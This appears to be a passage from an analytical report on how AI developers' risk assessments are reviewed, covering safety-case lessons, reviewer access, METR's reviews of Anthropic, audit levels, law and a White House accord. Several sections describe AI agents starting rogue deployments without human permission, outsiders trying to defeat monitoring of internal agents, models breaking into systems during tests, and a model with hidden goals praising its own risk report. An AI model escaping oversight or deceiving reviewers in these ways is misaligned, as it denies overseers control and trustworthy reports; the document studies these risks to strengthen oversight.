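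The interviews by Diemert and colleagues show what practitioners do, but not how well it works. All 19 participants had used some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. Only five described checking each step of an argument to see whether the premises supported the conclusion. One participant thought the industry relied too much on peer review. Another's organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When staff there first searched deliberately for doubts, they found about 25 problems they had never noticed, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

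This is one person's recollection, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. The earlier safety cases are still a useful comparison, because they suggest that the problems came to light because of the new method, not simply because there was a safety case.

### Leveson's objection

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases can make people less likely to find danger, because having to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. Independent review does not fully remove this bias, because the reviewer starts with the author's argument and evidence. Leveson wanted engineers to try instead to show how a system could be unsafe.

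The Nimrod case supports much of this argument. Everyone expected the aircraft to be safe, and nobody looked hard for evidence against it. But hazard H73 complicates the argument, because BAE Systems had looked for hazards and recorded the right one. The failure came afterwards, when people left that hazard unassessed and then called it tolerable. Changing the goal from proving safety to finding danger would not have helped much unless somebody also had to finish assessing the hazards.

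Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias is real but blame it on how the cases are written. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He agreed with Kelly and the engineer John McDermid that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is necessary. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes a process where engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe, and contends that this will help more than new notations or software. Defeaters and counter-cases serve the same purpose.

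Even according to these replies, a safety case is only as good as the search for problems behind it. The replies are a convincing defence of the method, since under any approach someone eventually has to decide that a system is safe enough, and that person can be biased too. But they are less convincing as a description of normal practice, because only 12 of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters, and many began writing safety cases because a standard or contract required one.

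### What carries over to AI

Engineers in established industries can check many of their judgments against experience. Maintenance records could have corrected the estimated leak rate for the Nimrod, but AI developers have no records of past AI-enabled pandemics to check their estimates against. Near misses, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers, are the closest substitute, so a reviewer should ask for a full list of them.

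Designs and uses are also more stable in other industries. The Military Aviation Authority explains that in commercial aviation, manufacturers, maintenance companies and airlines can each make their own safety argument because they all work in a "stable and well-understood context". Military aircraft do more varied and dangerous jobs, so each needs a single safety case that covers everything. A general-purpose AI model is closer to the military aircraft, since its users may ask it to do almost anything. AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and at that rate it would publish 8 to 16 reports in the time the Nimrod team took to produce one safety case.

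Other industries also have agreed standards against which a reviewer can check a claim, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. AI developers mostly set their own limits, in words rather than numbers. Feakins and colleagues see a deeper difference in how safety is argued. The argument that an aircraft is safe rests on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. They find that much of the research on safety cases for advanced AI relies instead on nobody having found a serious problem in the finished system.

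These differences make it harder to show that an AI model is safe, but people approved the Nimrod safety case for other reasons. Nobody properly used the aircraft's decades of operating data. People left reports unread and work unfinished, and engineers relied on a fire system that did not exist. AI companies can make the same mistakes. Anthropic made much the same mistake as those engineers when it relied on classifiers that did not cover its contractors.

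The "safe anyway" assumption also applies to AI. Several of Anthropic's claims about misalignment depend on its having seen no severe problem in earlier models. Thirty years of flying could not show that a later modification was safe, and AI developers have only months of experience with each model before they replace it. A reviewer should therefore ask what has changed since the developer gained that experience, and which dangers it could not have revealed.

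Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers needed no inside knowledge to find dozens of weak inferences, so outsiders can do a useful part of the work from a published report. But the people most likely to notice the false statements in the Nimrod's safety case were the crews who flew and repaired the aircraft. Their counterparts at an AI company are the staff who run monitoring systems, manage contractors and handle incidents. A reviewer should ask them whether the report describes what they see.

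## Who reviews AI risk assessments, with what access and under which rules

An outside reviewer can interview a developer's staff, read its logs or test its unreleased models only if the developer agrees. Developers therefore have a lot of control over which of their judgments outsiders can test.

### Access, expertise and independence

Suppose a reviewer wants to check the invented developer's claim that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get weapons help, on every route to the model. What the developer provides determines how much of this claim the reviewer can test.

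| Access | What the reviewer can test |
|---|---|
| The published report | Whether 99% follows from the results the developer describes |
| Records of the 400 test attempts | Whether only four got through, and whether the testers tried anything new |
| The model with its safeguards running | Whether the reviewer's own attacks fail as often |
| Internal systems and the staff who run them | Whether some route to the model has no safeguards |

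Access to the running model is worth a lot here. The developer's estimate reaches its limit if 4% of attempts get through. If a reviewer made 74 attempts and all of them failed, it could be 95% confident that the rate for attacks like its own was below 4%:

$$(1 - 0.04)^{74} \approx 0.05$$

But those 74 attempts would not have exposed a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor traffic, because the reviewer would probably have used a route where the classifiers worked.

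Reviewers also need to know the subject. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it did not examine in depth whether AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, which relied on the classifiers that had not covered the contractors. Anthropic later had to correct this part of the report, which readers could have wrongly assumed METR had checked.

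The people with the best access and expertise usually work for the developer. For its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) showed every redacted passage to METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Employees know where to look for problems, but their employer wants to release the model. Formal independence doesn't guarantee scrutiny either, since the Nimrod's independent adviser approved the safety case without reading the reports.

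### When Anthropic must accept an outside review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, requires an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and only if the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out that much. In other cases, the company promises only to "work toward" regular outside reviews, which it describes as an experiment.

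Anthropic's own rule-out can therefore make the review optional. METR found the February argument for that rule-out inadequate, yet under these rules the same rule-out would remove the obligation to let anyone check it. A model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger a compulsory review either.

The condition about redactions is weak in a different way, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the argument about automated research, although the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence such as the staff survey.

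The terms of a full review are fairly strong. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic may redact only what it needs to in order to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

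Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, as long as someone reads each one. This would let biologists review the sections on weapons, but every reviewer could miss a judgment that connects two sections. Thirty days is also short, given that METR took 52 days from starting its review of the automated research section on March 6 to sending Anthropic the final versions on April 27. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover.

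On April 29, 2026, the Trust gained the power to request a review of any risk report, whatever the model's abilities or the extent of the redactions. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that holds the company to its mission. The new power could make up for both weaknesses in the compulsory rule, but the Trust may choose a private review, which would not help the public.

The Trust did not request a review of the August report before publication, as The Next Web and Mowshowitz pointed out. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one next time. METR, an outside group, did review the section on misalignment.

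About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right officer approved a rule-out without assessing whether the evidence justified it.

### METR's working terms

METR reviewed the argument about automated research under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement to the report and let it question staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also used Anthropic's answers to its questions and material from its earlier sabotage review, for which METR had received the unredacted report (METR, 2026). METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, so the company had time to correct mistakes and supply more evidence.

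Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto publication. It used neither power, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. The veto was limited because METR could say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. A greater worry is that a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften its criticism in advance, which readers could not detect.

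### Outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, outside parties test a model's capabilities or safeguards if the company decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts about the evidence. In November 2025, Google DeepMind named several outside testers of its Gemini 3 Pro model, including the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies scheming.

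Such tests can provide good evidence about a model, but a tester who measures one ability may not get to judge whether the developer's overall conclusion follows. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming argument examined the reasoning, but the reviewers had little contact with the company.

Outsiders have also examined how OpenAI uses AI internally. METR has tried to defeat the monitoring of internal AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and has investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face hacking incident. An auditor could use this work to check claims about monitoring, even if the developer has not commissioned a review of its whole risk assessment.

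### METR's own risk assessment

An outsider who writes a risk assessment can choose the question, while a reviewer of a developer's report starts with the developer's list of dangers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

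Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about those models' capabilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

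METR considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust, and it expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. Because METR assessed companies rather than product releases, it could cover models the public had never used.

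The companies had no right to approve the public text. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But a company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and no one would announce it, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR also made judgments about what to publish. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned that they had done so only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and some of these decisions.

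An outside assessment needs the same scrutiny as a developer's, because "plausibly" and "highly robust" leave as much room for interpretation as "very low". The two review agreements also protect readers in different ways. Anthropic could have blocked the text of the automated research review, but it could not have hidden that the review was taking place. In the four-company exercise, no participant could block the report, though one could withdraw and keep its withdrawal hidden. A better agreement would prevent companies from either blocking publication or hiding a withdrawal.

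### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know what the auditor could have detected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

| Level | What the auditor could verify | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for developers of the most capable models |
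| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to unpublished information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and that the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

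The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the levels might differ. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five employees, so it had to trust the company's account of what they said. An auditor with AAL-2 access might interview all 16 participants. At AAL-4, the auditor could also rule out that the company had invented or hidden answers.

Better access would let auditors establish what people said and did, but some judgments would remain. Even if every record were proven genuine, someone would still have to decide whether a model "near the border" of a threshold had crossed it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of only checking a company against the criteria it selected, which would at least add a second judgment. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop being true.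 For example, an audit of the invented developer's safeguards would lapse when the developer gave the model a permanent memory.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and other organisations that could do such work, although they don't necessarily endorse every claim. Their experience is useful, but some of their employers would benefit if more auditing were done.

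### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have rules about how developers explain their conclusions on risk. The EU's go furthest towards outside assessment.

| | Explaining the conclusion | Outside assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, and state when it would no longer hold | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Voluntary, but a way to comply with duties in the AI Act that have applied since August 2025 and that the European Commission has had power to enforce since August 2026 |
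| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Developers disclose how far they involved outsiders, but don't have to involve any | Took effect January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, after amendments | Similar to California's | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

A developer that follows the EU code can skip independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators who do take part test the model but don't have to review the developer's justification. The AI Office can question the justification, but outsiders may never see it in full.

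California's law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest underestimate could be legal. A record of the alternatives and dissent that the developer considered would help show whether its judgment was reasonable. An auditor checking legal compliance may also need documents besides Anthropic's main policy, since Anthropic deals with the law's definitions outside that policy.

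### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government was considering giving the accord legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

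The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on these:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

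Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply, and those standards are internal.

It is also unclear whether these auditors would examine a risk report at all. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls would address the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but an auditor could confirm that they work without reading the company's argument about biological weapons.

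Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or choose a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work. She also argues that an audit needs both people who understand model behaviour and people who can assess a company's controls.

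Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules. Its summary says a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." Strict qualifications could bring such firms more business and shut out smaller research groups. The gaps that Desai and the commentary describe are real, but someone without a stake in the market should decide how to fill them.

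### Who pays the reviewer

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to avoid upsetting that company, which can also look for a more agreeable auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for agreeable auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

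Experimental evidence suggests that such changes can help. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues examined pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgments about a catastrophe.

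Anthropic's policy excludes review teams that rely "entirely" on AI developers for their income, standing and success. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would still be allowed under this rule. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. It has no fee to lose but could still lose access, and its account of its four-company assessment shows that this risk affected its decisions.

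### Claude's review of the August report

In August, Anthropic asked a copy of Claude Mythos 5 to check whether the company's draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model was not independent of Anthropic and was itself one of the models the report covered. According to The Next Web, it could search internal Slack channels, documents and code, and the review took 24 minutes. METR's human reviewers of the misalignment section worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

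Claude began by stating its conflict of interest, then called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

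Anthropic published the report despite the criticisms, which it called fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

Claude's favourable verdict is weak evidence because it is about equally likely from a well-behaved model or one with hidden goals. The first would probably describe an honest report as candid, and the second would have a reason to praise any report that rated its risk as low. The review is therefore least reliable if Claude has hidden goals, which is the case that matters most. The criticisms are more useful because people can check them. Staff can look up which evaluations leaked, and an outside reviewer with access to the redacted incident could judge whether Claude was right about its importance.

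Claude also reported that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk rating, and that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company". A person would take much longer to find such dissent in thousands of messages, so searching for it may be the best use of an AI reviewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to analyse information that is too sensitive to show auditors. This would count as outside review only if the auditors chose the model, wrote its instructions and confirmed which records it could search. Otherwise the developer could steer the result by leaving out just one Slack channel.
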